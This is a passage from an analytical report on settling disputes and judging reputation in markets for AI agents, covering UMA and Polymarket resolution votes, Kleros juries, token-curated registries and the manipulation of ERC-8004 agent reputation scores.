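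In the law firm's case, a voter with a personal interest in the result is a more realistic danger than someone buying the whole vote, which would make no sense for a $14,000 bond. Voting on the wrong side costs a holder of 100,000 tokens, worth $51,000, only $51. If the seller's acquittal is worth $10,000 to that holder, a dishonest vote is profitable when it has more than about a 0.5% chance of changing the outcome, leaving aside any fall in the token's price. Polymarket told Devor that slashing gives voters "strong financial disincentives" to vote against a verifiable outcome. UMA, more candidly, describes its penalties as small and says the real security comes from voters' interest in the token's value.

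### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025 Polymarket users had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Trump before April, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Someone proposed "Yes" as the result, though there was no agreement yet. After a challenge, the question went to UMA's voters. Polymarket published a clarification that it was too early to resolve the bet, but the voters still chose "Yes". The two governments signed a deal on 30 April, after the bet's deadline.

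Reports at the time blamed a single large holder, said to have cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. One of the three may be a wallet described on CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* page, which had gathered over 1.3 million tokens to attack a Ukraine-themed market. CoinDesk added that nobody appeared to have made much money. That weakens the theory that somebody bought the verdict for profit, though it doesn't prove the vote was honest.

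A 25% share of the votes could not have been enough either. The remaining support had to come from holders who believed the answer, had their own bets on it, or expected it to win. A large holder can influence that last group without paying them anything. Once voters know that a quarter of the votes will go to "Yes", "Yes" becomes a safer guess at how the majority will vote, and each voter who switches to it makes it safer still.

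Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification and its users' expectations. It refused to refund people who had bet that there would be no deal by the end of March, writing that "this wasn't a market failure". This is correct in a narrow sense, since there was a proposal, a challenge and a vote, and the contract paid out the winning answer. UMA's rules define the correct answer as the one that reaches the threshold, so a completed vote can never count as a malfunction.

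Polymarket had treated an earlier case differently. CoinDesk reported that nearly all UMA voters had found that Trump's son Barron was probably not involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT, while Polymarket considered it "conclusive" that he was. Devor reports that, in what appears to be the same case, Polymarket refunded traders and declared that UMA had resolved it wrongly. Polymarket could therefore decide case by case whether to refund bettors after a bad verdict.

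### A whitelist for proposers

In July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new version of UMA's contract for Polymarket, and UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August. The main change, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, was that only approved addresses could propose how a bet should resolve. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) explained that the resolution of disputes stayed open, so some reports were wrong to say that the whitelist covered voters. The whitelist might have kept somebody from proposing "Yes" too early on the mineral deal, but it wouldn't have reduced the large holder's votes.

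Bad proposals were a problem. According to Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist*, the first whitelist had 40 addresses, which had made 96% of the proposals in the previous three months. Those proposals were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the rest. By these figures, the other 4% of proposals contained about two-thirds of the errors. In disputed cases, "right" means matching what UMA's voters decided, so a good record doesn't show that a proposer was correct about an ambiguous question.

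UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month after enforcement began on 5 September. The drop in errors is close to what the earlier accuracy figures would predict. The list had grown to 177 addresses by November. Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, manages it and can change the entry rules at its discretion, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*.

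The fall in disputes didn't last. Bloomberg counted 230 in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. Polymarket was growing quickly, and told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the past year. But good proposers can't prevent disputes about what a question means. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes a bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last six days of May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. People could agree on these dates and still disagree about whether the sale had to become public before the deadline. Polymarket posted a bulletin saying that the sale did have to be public by then, but Polymarket couldn't override the vote.

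A market for agents would have the same trouble with its contracts. The law firm might have ordered "accurate summaries of the main holding in each ruling". If the seller summarised the lower court's reasoning in 40 rulings that the higher court had upheld, voters would have to decide what "main holding" meant. Even if they examined every file perfectly, they would still have to guess how other voters would interpret the phrase.

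Token holders still judged disputes in late 2026, at least on Polymarket's international platform; its newer American platform doesn't use UMA. In July, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited new contracts connecting Polymarket to UMA and found that disputes would continue to go to the token vote. The first dispute over a bet opens a new request, and the bet follows the newest request even if voters later decide the original one. The system also relies on people with special permissions to open requests, finalise results and upgrade the code. The audit mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can resolve a bet separately, which could help if one got stuck.

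In the same month, a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth was open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). On 6 December, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (EconoTimes) reported that traders had challenged two "Yes" proposals in another bet, about activity in wallets linked to Bitcoin's anonymous inventor.

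### Nine wallets, ten wallets

The circulating claim that nine holders command over half of the vote in most Polymarket disputes seems to combine two investigations from May 2026. In Bloomberg, *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions* (Nicole and Pogkas) found that nine wallets had cast roughly half of all UMA votes on Polymarket over three years. In the Wall Street Journal, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes, according to Chepkova's (2026) summary in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*.

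Both findings point to heavy concentration, but Bloomberg's nine wallets are the same throughout, while the largest ten can change from one dispute to the next. Neither finding establishes that the holders act together. Half of the vote is more than enough to block an answer, but imposing one takes 65%. Since one person can own several wallets, even fewer people may be involved.

Many voters also bet on the questions they judge. The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found a voter with a direct stake in the outcome in about 20% of disputes. In Devor's random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period, 36 (72%) had voters with active bets on the question, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets. Chance alone can't explain the gap between the two rates, but the two analyses covered different periods and may have used different methods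 to match wallets to accounts. Neither rate can include people who kept their betting and voting wallets apart.

The perfect match between bets and votes is weaker evidence of corruption than it looks, because someone who sincerely believes that a bet should resolve to "Yes" will probably buy "Yes" shares and vote the same way. Detecting corruption would require finding people who voted against the evidence because of their bets, and in ambiguous cases there is little agreement about what the evidence supports. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes were too small to affect any outcome. That may be true of the votes themselves, but an announced vote can also sway other voters, as the Trump–Xi bet illustrates.

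A UMA community group removed the voter known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. He admitted that he regularly voted on questions he had bet on, and told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". His remark is crude but describes a real problem. UMA pays people for holding tokens and matching the majority, so the voters with the best reason to study a question closely are often those who have money on the answer. In an agent market, those voters would be sellers, their customers and their competitors.

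### Kleros and its juries

Kleros assigns each case to a few people instead of all token holders. Clément Lesaege, Federico Ast and William George describe the design in its whitepaper. Would-be jurors stake a token called PNK in a court that handles a certain type of dispute, and the system randomly draws a jury, often with three seats. A person with twice the stake has twice the chance of each seat, and can fill more than one. Jurors look at the evidence and vote. Those who voted for the final verdict share the fees and take part of the stake of those who didn't.

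Either side can appeal to a new jury with twice as many seats plus one, so three jurors become seven, then fifteen. The final verdict determines which jurors get paid in every round, so a juror in the first round has to predict how later, larger juries would vote. This resembles one of Buterin's defences and has the same weakness if jurors expect an attacker to control the last round.

Small juries save money. Three jurors could each be paid $100 to spend an hour comparing summaries with rulings, and the $300 total is affordable on a $9,000 job. UMA has no separate fee for reading the evidence. A ten-cent summary is worth too little to justify paying for Kleros or any other human check.

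Random selection also makes bribery harder, since an attacker can't know in advance which stakers to approach. But it can buy stake and wait for its own accounts to fill the seats. If everyone else votes honestly, the chance that an attacker controls most of a jury depends on its share of the stake:

| Attacker's share of stake | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 15 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 7% | 2% |
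| 60% | 65% | 71% | 79% |

Appeals quickly reduce the chance that an attacker with a quarter of the stake will win, but they help an attacker that already has a majority. The honest side must also be able to pay for them. In a dispute over $30 worth of summaries, the first verdict may be final, despite a 16% chance that it is corrupt.

An ordinary court has at least once enforced an arbitration award based on a Kleros jury's decision. A judge in the Mexican state of Jalisco did so in 2021, in a dispute over a rented property. The contract named the parties and provided for arbitration, and a human arbitrator turned the jury's verdict into an award that the judge could recognise. If a seller of archive reviews were anonymous, a court would have nobody to enforce an award against.

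### Low turnout and rented votes

UMA and Kleros borrowed token voting from the way many blockchain projects govern themselves. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), token holders vote on spending and rule changes. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis examined ten major DAOs in 2022 and found that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Most of the other holders could abstain without changing the result, which is one reason many don't vote.

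Low turnout makes it cheaper to control a vote. If holders of only 20% of the tokens vote, someone with just over 10% of all tokens can outvote everyone else. UMA penalises stakers who don't vote. It estimated that 18 to 20 million tokens were used in an average vote before a 2023 upgrade introduced this penalty. Judging by Devor's figures, the current supply is around 90 million, so a typical vote involved perhaps a fifth of the tokens. The penalty doesn't apply to unstaked tokens, and it may lead people to vote without looking at the question.

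Getting votes can also cost much less than buying tokens. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a single transaction, used it to gain a large voting majority in Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, and approved a proposal that sent the project's funds to the attacker. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept roughly $80 million after repaying the loan. UMA's voting rounds and seven-day exit delay prevent this particular attack, because tokens locked for a week can't be used to repay a loan within one transaction.

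Votes can also be rented without such a loan. In April 2025 a buyer paid a service called LobbyFi 5 ETH, then less than $10,000, for about 19 million votes in a committee election at Arbitrum, a large network built on Ethereum. The tokens behind those votes were worth more than $5 million, so the buyer paid less than 0.2% of their value. The owners kept their tokens and received a share of the fee. UMA's safety condition assumes that whoever controls the votes will lose money when the token's price falls. A renter avoids that loss because he doesn't own the tokens, and a small owner who rents out his votes may think they are too few to matter.

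### Delegation and quadratic voting

Delegation is a common remedy for low turnout. It lets holders who don't have time to study proposals lend their votes to someone who does. Suppose an attacker owns 11% of the tokens and turnout is usually only 20% of tokens. The attacker then has a majority of the votes cast. If delegation raises turnout to 60%, the attacker has less than a fifth of the votes and can no longer win alone.

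But delegation means fewer people cast those votes. If five delegates cast most of them, a briber has to persuade only three or four people, who may own few tokens and so lose little when the price falls. LobbyFi sells votes that holders have delegated to it. UMA's standard version of delegation only lets a staker vote from a second wallet while keeping the tokens in a safer one, and nobody can use it to vote for several stakers. This prevents the simplest kind of vote rental, but also leaves busy holders without an expert to vote for them. UMA notes that others could build pooled voting on top of its contracts, which would bring back both the benefit and the risk.

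Quadratic voting reduces the power of large token holders by making the cost of votes the square of their number, so 10 votes cost 100 tokens and 100 votes cost 10,000. A holder with 5 million tokens could cast about 2,236 votes, while a thousand holders with 5,000 tokens each could together cast about 70,700. Under ordinary token voting, each side would have 5 million votes.

The large holder can undo this by spreading its tokens over a thousand accounts, which gives it the same 70,700 votes as the thousand real people. Splitting 5 million tokens equally among even three accounts, the number reported in the mineral deal vote, would have raised the holder's votes from 2,236 to about 3,870. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable way to check that each account belongs to a different person. Without one, it mainly penalises large holders who don't split their tokens. A market that could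 check this for voters could also check it for sellers, and would then have less need for an anonymous jury.

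## Registries curated by token holders

UMA and Kleros use votes to settle disputes after a job has gone wrong. In a token-curated registry, token holders hold a similar vote before anyone hires a seller, to decide whether customers will see it. They can later vote to remove a seller that turns out to fake its work.

### From application to payout

Goldin, in *Token-Curated Registries 1.0*, set out the design that later registries adapted. Suppose a registry of legal summarisers has a token that trades at $1. One application might go like this:

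1. A seller applies and deposits 100 tokens, worth $100.
2. For a week, any token holder can challenge the application. If nobody does, the seller joins the list and its deposit stays locked for as long as it remains there.
3. A holder who suspects that the seller fakes its summaries challenges it and deposits another 100 tokens.
4. Holders submit hidden votes and later reveal them. Holders of 1,500 tokens vote to reject the seller, and holders of 500 vote to accept it.
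5. The seller forfeits its 100 tokens. The contract pays 50 to the challenger, who also gets the deposit back, and divides the other 50 among the holders who voted to reject.

If the seller had won, it would have received 50 of the challenger's tokens, and the holders who voted to accept it would have shared the rest. Voters on the losing side keep all their tokens in Goldin's version, though some later registries take a portion.

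A holder who committed 15 tokens to the winning side earns half a token, or 50 cents, whether she checked the seller's work or guessed. If a coin flip matches the majority half the time and a careful check matches it 90% of the time, checking earns her an extra 20 cents on average. The amounts were smaller on adChain, one of the first such registries. MarTech's *MetaX launches a blockchain-based whitelist of websites* gives a minimum challenge deposit of 100 tokens and a token price of 6 cents, so the whole deposit was worth $6 and the same check would have earned about an extra cent.

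*When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?*, a 2018 note by the economist Alex Tabarrok, turns this into a general condition. Suppose information about an applicant costs C and points to the right verdict with probability p, and N voters with equal holdings buy it. Buying it beats guessing only if

(p − ½) × (½ × deposit) / N > C

With a $100 deposit and information that is right 90% of the time, the left side is $20/N, so the voters together can justify at most $20 of research. If comparing a few summaries with the rulings takes $40 worth of somebody's time, no voter will do it unless the deposit is at least $200.

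The challenger has a better reason to examine applicants, but also more to lose. A successful challenge gains 50 tokens and a failed one loses 100, so challenging makes sense only for someone more than two-thirds sure of winning. For someone 90% sure, a challenge is worth $35 on average. If only one applicant in ten deserves a challenge, that falls to $3.50 per applicant examined, because examining a good applicant earns nothing. As in the inspection game, checking becomes less profitable as the applicants improve.

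### The token-price argument

Goldin relied mainly on the price of the holders' own tokens, rather than on these rewards, to motivate good curation. That price should rise when sellers buy tokens to join a list that customers trust. The registry therefore needs its own token, since good curation would have no effect on the price of Bitcoin. The same incentive should discourage holders from rejecting every applicant to keep the deposits, because nobody would pay to join an empty list.

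None of this happens unless sellers want a listing. A new registry struggles to attract sellers because it has few customers, and customers have little reason to use it until more sellers join. Goldin recognised this problem and knew of no proven solution. Civil, which ran a token-curated list of newsrooms, raised $1.4 million in its token sale against a minimum target of $8 million, according to The Block's *ConsenSys is reexamining once prominent Token Foundry after Civil unrest* (2018). Poynter (2020) reported that more than 100 member organisations were still publishing through Civil when its founder decided that it wasn't sustainable and closed it.

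Civil's closure counts against Goldin's claim that a registry can carry on indefinitely without its creators. Civil relied on a company to develop it, and MEDLab's *Civil* describes its registry as ultimately accountable to a council of people. The closure was a business failure, and doesn't show that Civil's voters chose bad newsrooms.

The token's price also has to follow the quality of the list, but the two are only loosely linked. Customers read the list without needing a token, so demand comes from sellers' deposits, and 500 mediocre sellers lock up the same 50,000 tokens as 500 excellent ones. Admitting everyone might therefore support the price for a while, until customers noticed and sellers left. The price also moves with the rest of the cryptocurrency market, which The Block said had "fallen off a cliff" by November 2018. A holder who lost most of her money that year could not have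 told from the loss whether she had voted well.

A falling token price also makes applications cheaper. Goldin noted that token holders might then receive more applications than they could examine, and would have to vote to raise the minimum deposit.

Even if the token price did follow the quality of the listings, most holders would have little reason to check listings and vote. Suppose there are a million tokens worth $1 each, and one bad listing would lower their price by 1%. Together, holders would lose $10,000, but someone with 15 tokens would lose only 15 cents, and her vote would rarely decide the outcome. Someone with 100,000 tokens would lose $1,000 and might well spend $40 on checking. The argument therefore works best when a few people own much of the supply, although they might collude.

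*Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (Tsoukalas and Falk, 2020) studies this trade-off in a model where holders receive imperfect information about a product and vote on its quality. Larger holders put in more effort because they gain more when the token rises, and they would do the same if every voter had equal weight. Weighting votes by tokens usually makes the result less accurate, because a small holder with excellent information has little influence. Voters who understand the system can correct for this by exaggerating or toning down their votes, but the correction is incomplete if even one voter reports what she believes. The model averages numerical scores, so its results may not fully apply to a registry's yes-or-no vote. Equal weights would also share the weakness of quadratic voting, since large holders could split their tokens across accounts.

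### When good sellers lose the vote

In a second model, holders may reject a good seller even when they all know it is good. *Token Curated Registries* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) assumes that everyone can see an applicant's quality and knows exactly how a listing would change the token's price. One holder decides whether to challenge the applicant, and the rest vote. Losing voters forfeit a share of their tokens to the winners.

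With more than two voters, a split vote is never stable, because anyone on the losing side would do better by switching. A unanimous vote is stable whether it accepts or rejects the applicant, whatever the applicant's quality. A voter who expects everyone else to reject a good seller will lose tokens by supporting it. If the seller would raise the token's price, all the voters would be better off accepting it together, but the rules give them no reason to expect one another to do so.

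The model also shows why someone might challenge a good seller. A holder with t tokens may gain from a challenge if the listing would raise the token's price by a smaller fraction than

(deposit × challenger's share) / t

In the example, the numerator is 50 tokens. If listing a good seller would raise the price by 0.1%, anyone with fewer than 50,000 tokens would earn more by winning a challenge than from the price rise. Whether they challenge depends on how they expect others to vote. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari couldn't derive when a challenge is certain, so they assumed that it is certain below some level of quality. They also suggested that the final list might depend on the order in which sellers apply, since voters might become more selective as the list improves.

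Tabarrok gives a real example of voters agreeing on the wrong answer. AdChain's list was meant to show advertisers which websites were genuine, yet its voters rejected Facebook and the *New York Times*. In his account, each voter correctly guessed that most of the others disliked the two companies. The voters may instead have disagreed about what belonged on the list, since Facebook isn't a publisher in the usual sense. Either way, an advertiser who relied on the list would have avoided two websites with enormous human audiences.

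### Paying holders to vote

All these models assume that holders vote. In the worked example, holders voted with only 2,000 of a million tokens, so someone with slightly more than $2,000 could have outvoted everyone. Goldin expected holders to vote with only a minority of tokens at any time and considered this an open problem.

In *Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism*, Wang and Krishnamachari (2018) proposed creating new tokens for those who vote. After each vote, participants' holdings grow by 2%, while everyone else's stay the same and lose value as the supply increases. They simulated 100 voters deciding on 50 items. About half of the voters were "engaged" and voted 80% of the time, while the others voted 20%. Informed voters were right 85% of the time and uninformed voters 15%. They measured the registry's total value as the number of correct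 decisions minus mistakes.

The bonus alone would multiply an engaged voter's tokens by about 2.2 over the 50 votes, and the others' by 1.2. When 90% of voters were informed, informed and engaged voters ended up the richest. When only 10% were informed, the registry and the extra tokens were worthless. At a rate of 5%, uninformed people who voted often did better than informed people who seldom voted.

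Wang and Krishnamachari fixed each voter's habits in advance, so their simulation shows who would profit from the bonus but not whether it would persuade anyone to vote more or to check sellers before voting. A holder who accepts every seller without checking collects the same 2% as one who checks each of them.

Other proposals aim to improve the votes themselves. *Token-curated registry (TCR) in a scholarly journal* (Kosmarski and Gordiychuk, 2020) would require voters to submit a review of a paper before voting on it. This would have made lazy voting more work in 2020, but a language model can now write the review. *Token-Curated Registry with Citation Graph* (Ito and Tanaka, 2019) would choose reviewers whose own entries are well cited and closely related to the new one. It assumes that each person has exactly one entry, which rules out Sybil identities. On a list of legal summarisers,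 this system would favour the applicant's competitors as reviewers.

### adChain's early record

The advertising technology company MetaX launched the adChain registry in April 2018 to give advertisers a list of websites with real visitors, because fraudulent sites use automated traffic to collect advertising money. Gutierrez (2018), in *adChain Registry*, reported MetaX's objections that the owners of conventional lists set the standards and that some let publishers pay for a place.

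MetaX told MarTech that the registry had attracted "at least 100 participants" in its first week. The company acknowledged that people could vote from several wallets, and it relied on other members to notice. Neither account gives the number of websites listed, the number of challenges or the share of tokens that voted. Ito and Tanaka cited the registry's web page in April 2019, so the page was still up a year after the launch, though the list may not have been in use.

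This is too little evidence to judge how accurate adChain's voters were overall. The rejections of Facebook and the *New York Times* were striking errors, but a full count might show that such errors were either common or rare.

### Kleros Curate

Kleros has a much longer record. Its registry system, Curate, sends challenged entries to the small paid juries described in the previous section, so it doesn't have to wait for thousands of token holders to vote. Most of the activity is in Scout, a group of registries that attach names and other details to blockchain addresses and tokens. Without such a label, a user about to send money sees only a long string of characters.

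In its annual update, Kleros (2026) reported more than 200,000 tagged addresses, over 16,000 individual submissions and 508 disputes in its curation court, 235 of them in 2025. If the submission and dispute counts cover the same lists, there was roughly one dispute for every 31 submissions. Several services for looking up blockchain transactions use the data.

The registries were still active in May 2026, but they don't depend on the demand that Goldin imagined. According to Kleros' *Registry Contribution Guidelines*, the Kleros team and community contributors filled them initially. Kleros now pays for entries. Kleros' *May 2026* (2026) announced a pool of 100,000 PNK, its own token, for each of three registries that month. Each pool had 93,000 PNK for new entries and 7,000 for removals, with up to 500 PNK for each entry or removal. A person can therefore earn as much for finding a bad entry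 as for adding a good one, but at the maximum rate the removal money covers only 14 payments, compared with 186 for new entries.

These payments make up for weak demand among applicants, but they also attract submissions that nobody needs. By 2026 Kleros had stopped paying for several common types of contract and for tags that the main look-up services already had.

Kleros reported that jurors in one of its curation courts seemed to follow earlier votes when those votes were visible. It proposed a parallel court with hidden voting and planned to compare the two. Goldin had considered hidden votes essential from the start.

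### Lists of facts and lists of quality

The Kleros registries mostly record facts that anyone can check against a project's own documents, such as which project a contract belongs to. Kleros' *Token² Curated Registry*, the documentation for an earlier list, warns that an entry means only that the token's details are correct, not that the token is secure or honest. Civil's token holders had to judge journalism. AdChain fell somewhere in between. It described its entries as "high-quality web publishers with authentic human audiences". Whether an audience is human is a fact, but outsiders can't easily check it, and "high-quality" is a matter of opinion.

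Tabarrok's condition gives a reason to expect lists of facts to do better than lists based on quality. Checking a name against a website takes a few minutes, so C is small, and the answer is usually clear, so p is close to 1. Voters can also expect each other to find the same answer. When they judge quality, voters may find it easier to guess what the others like than to find out what is good.

The record is consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because it covers only three projects and Kleros also has juries, subsidies and a team that has kept developing the software. A list of newsrooms with the same support might also have survived.

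A registry of agents could use the distinction by asking narrower questions. Holders could confirm that a payment address belongs to the company named in the entry, or that an agent opened all of the rulings in a standard test. They would find it much harder to agree on whether the agent is a "good legal summariser". The law firm would get less information from the narrow list, but that information would be more reliable. Kleros has begun testing a curation court with AI agents as jurors. If these jurors are accurate and don't all miss the same things, they could make checking much cheaper.

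### When a listed agent changes

A listing describes an agent as it was when voters examined it. The agent's principal can replace the model, rewrite the instructions or sell the business the next day without changing the entry. Goldin called this "registry poisoning" and gave the example of a college that raises its fees after joining a list of affordable colleges. His remedy, which adChain adopted, was to let holders challenge existing entries at any time. But somebody has to notice the change first, which is harder with an agent because its instructions are usually private, whereas a college announces its fees.

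The deposit offers limited protection. Under both Goldin's and adChain's rules, a seller can leave the list whenever no challenge is under way. It could fake the $9,000 archive review, which saves it $8,000, and collect its 100 tokens the next morning. If holders have raised the minimum deposit and the seller hasn't topped up its own, it gets its deposit back even if it is challenged. The contract removes the entry and returns both deposits. A seller that expects a challenge could also have an accomplice make one first. Goldin's rules allow only one challenge to an entry at a time, so the accomplice would receive 50 of the forfeited tokens and halve the seller's loss. The law firm receives none of the money in any of these cases, because the contract divides a forfeited deposit between the challenger and the voters.

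Kleros has built a partial remedy called Stake Curate, a newer version of its Curate lists. On an ordinary Curate list, submitters get their deposits back after the entry joins the list, according to a Kleros development update (2026). Stake Curate keeps the deposit locked and requires the entry to go on meeting the rules. Anyone who finds a violation can claim the deposit. Stake Curate's first use is to certify investment vaults on a blockchain. An agent registry would also need to hold the deposit for some months after a seller left, for the same reason that bonds need a lock-up.

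Under version-locking, the entry would include digital fingerprints of the agent's code and instructions, along with the exact model version, the tools the agent may use and its owner. A change to any of these would suspend the listing until the new version had passed through the waiting period. If the entry is tied to an ERC-8004 number, which anyone can register, a contract could detect the transfer of that number to a new owner and suspend the listing without a vote. The contract would not detect a sale in which the old owner handed over the private key instead.

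The other changes are harder to detect. A fingerprint shows which files the seller submitted, but not which ones are running on its server. Hardware attestation would help, but not if the agent runs on a model rented from another company, which might update the model without the seller's knowledge.

Re-listing also takes time. With a one-week waiting period, an agent that changes every two weeks would be off the list half the time, and one that changes every week would never be on it. The registry could keep the old version listed while the new one waits, but this is dangerous if the update fixes a weakness to prompt injection. If 500 listed agents each changed once a month, holders would also face about 17 applications a day. At $40 each, examining them would cost $20,000 a month, and under the basic design, nobody is paid for examining a version that turns out to be fine.

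### Removing a malicious entry

The alternative is a store in which one company decides what to list, as with phone apps. For an agent's tools and skills, its main advantage is speed. The operator can hide an entry within minutes of a credible report, search the rest of the store for the same code, and restore the entry if the report was wrong. A registry has to hold a vote first. If holders have three days to submit their votes and three to reveal them, and 100 agents install a malicious tool every day, another 600 will have installed it by the time the contract removes it.

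A central operator still has to find malicious entries or rely on others to report them. It can also misuse its power of removal by taking down a competitor's tool or selling exemptions, much as MetaX complained that some advertising networks let publishers buy their way onto a list. A seller it removes may have nobody else to appeal to.

A registry could act faster by suspending an entry as soon as somebody challenges it. But then a competitor could risk $100 to take the archive-review seller off the list for six days, and each job the seller lost would cost it $1,000 in profit. The registry could require a larger deposit for immediate suspensions, but that would also deter honest researchers with little money. Or it could let a few trusted reviewers suspend entries and leave the final decision to the vote. Tabarrok similarly recommended giving trusted sources more influence, even in a decentralised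 registry, because they can check something once so that others don't have to.

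## Reputation scores on open agent registries

Unlike a token-curated registry, which admits sellers only after its voters approve them, ERC-8004 lets any agent register and leaves buyers to judge it by its feedback. The law firm could look up a summarising agent's number, see an average rating of 95 from forty reviewers, and hire it. How much the firm can rely on that average depends on who the reviewers are.

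Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the standard's launch on each until 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the files that agents and reviewers had linked to, and recorded transaction fees and x402 payments. Their data cover 173,473 agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
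| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

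Few of these agents appear to offer a working service. According to the study's abstract, 3%, 4% and 15% have a "live" service endpoint, an address where a customer could reach them. But the study's classification only requires the agent's file to declare an endpoint, so the share that would answer a request may be lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, 79% had a valid file that listed no service. One description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. Reserving a registration for later use is legitimate, but the number of registrations is a poor measure of the size of the market.

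### Four conditions for a usable score

The plain average of an agent's feedback failed all four conditions that Xiong and colleagues set for relying on an average rating. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average wherever they like. Each rating must come from a real transaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than it brings in.

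Scores are hard to compare because the standard lets reviewers attach any number and any tag. Some reviewers rate agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. Still others use the same field to report whether an agent is reachable (1 or 0) or how many dollars it has earned. On Base, 732 records tagged "revenues" average about 1,640. Comparing only records with the same tag helps only partly. The 19 Ethereum records tagged "review" have a median of 4 but go up to 100, evidently because some reviewers used stars and others used percentages.

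The average is also easy to move, because the contract accepts values up to 10³⁸. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one reviewer can bring the average to any target τ with a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

A marketplace could ignore anything outside the range from 0 to 100. An attacker would then need several top ratings to raise a score:

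k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

Suppose the summarising agent has ten ratings averaging 80, and the law firm hires only agents with at least 90. The formula gives 10 × 10 / 10, so ten more ratings of 100 would raise the average to 90. At the median fee on Base, those ten ratings cost 2.7 cents. Most agents have far fewer than ten ratings. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one more to reach 90, so the manipulation costs in the table are the price of posting one rating.

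Reviewers can back a rating with a link to a proof of payment or a record of the task, but hardly any do. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made even one stablecoin payment of the type that x402 uses. The other reviewers' ratings may still be genuine, because a customer may pay from one account and review from another, and a monitoring service can test whether an agent responds without buying anything. But 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no link to a file describing what they did or how to reach them, so it is unclear what their reviewers were rating.

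Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of manipulation with the money at stake by adding up the payments they could trace to each agent. The median on Base was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. The comparison is rough because it uses past earnings rather than what a better score would bring in. It also leaves out agents with no traceable payments and payments made through escrow. Still, at a quarter of a cent, a rating would be worth faking for almost any job, including a single ten-cent summary.

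### Reviewers with the same first funder

The contract stops an owner from using their own account to rate their agent, but the owner can open another one. A new account needs a few coins from another account to pay its first fee. Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first sent coins to each reviewer, grouped reviewers who shared a first funder, and flagged the groups as Sybil.

Exchanges commonly pay out many customers' withdrawals from the same few accounts, so two strangers who withdrew coins from one exchange into new accounts and then reviewed an agent could be falsely matched because they had the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts, but they do not mention excluding exchanges' payout wallets, which are usually ordinary accounts. A platform that opens accounts for its users and puts a few cents in each would cause the same false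 match.

The rule also misses some fake reviewers. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract, so the rule doesn't catch them. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Xiong and colleagues found them with a separate check.

The ratings also suggest that reviewers in some of the flagged groups coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. This group wrote 77% of all flagged feedback on that blockchain, so a few misclassified exchange customers would hardly change the result there. The 90.6% figure for Base is harder to judge without knowing how many of the flagged reviewers show a similar pattern.

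Coordinated reviewers may have motives other than promoting their own agents. After Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings, the median score of agents that still had other ratings fell by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if owners had been praising their own agents. On BNB Smart Chain it rose by 9 points, and on Base it barely moved. Someone who gives a score of 70 to hundreds of agents may be running an automated test or trying to make the registry look busy. But a buyer who mistakes 20 coordinated accounts for 20 independent customers will still be misled.

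Most affected agents had no other ratings. On Base, filtering leaves only 3,770 agents with any feedback, about 7% of those registered there.

### Smaller studies of Ethereum

Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found similar problems without tracing funders. The dataset covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours on launch day. By early April, Liu could retrieve and read descriptions for only 72 of them (0.7%). In the larger study, 29% of Ethereum agents had a valid file. Liu's figure is probably lower because so many launch-day registrations were placeholders.

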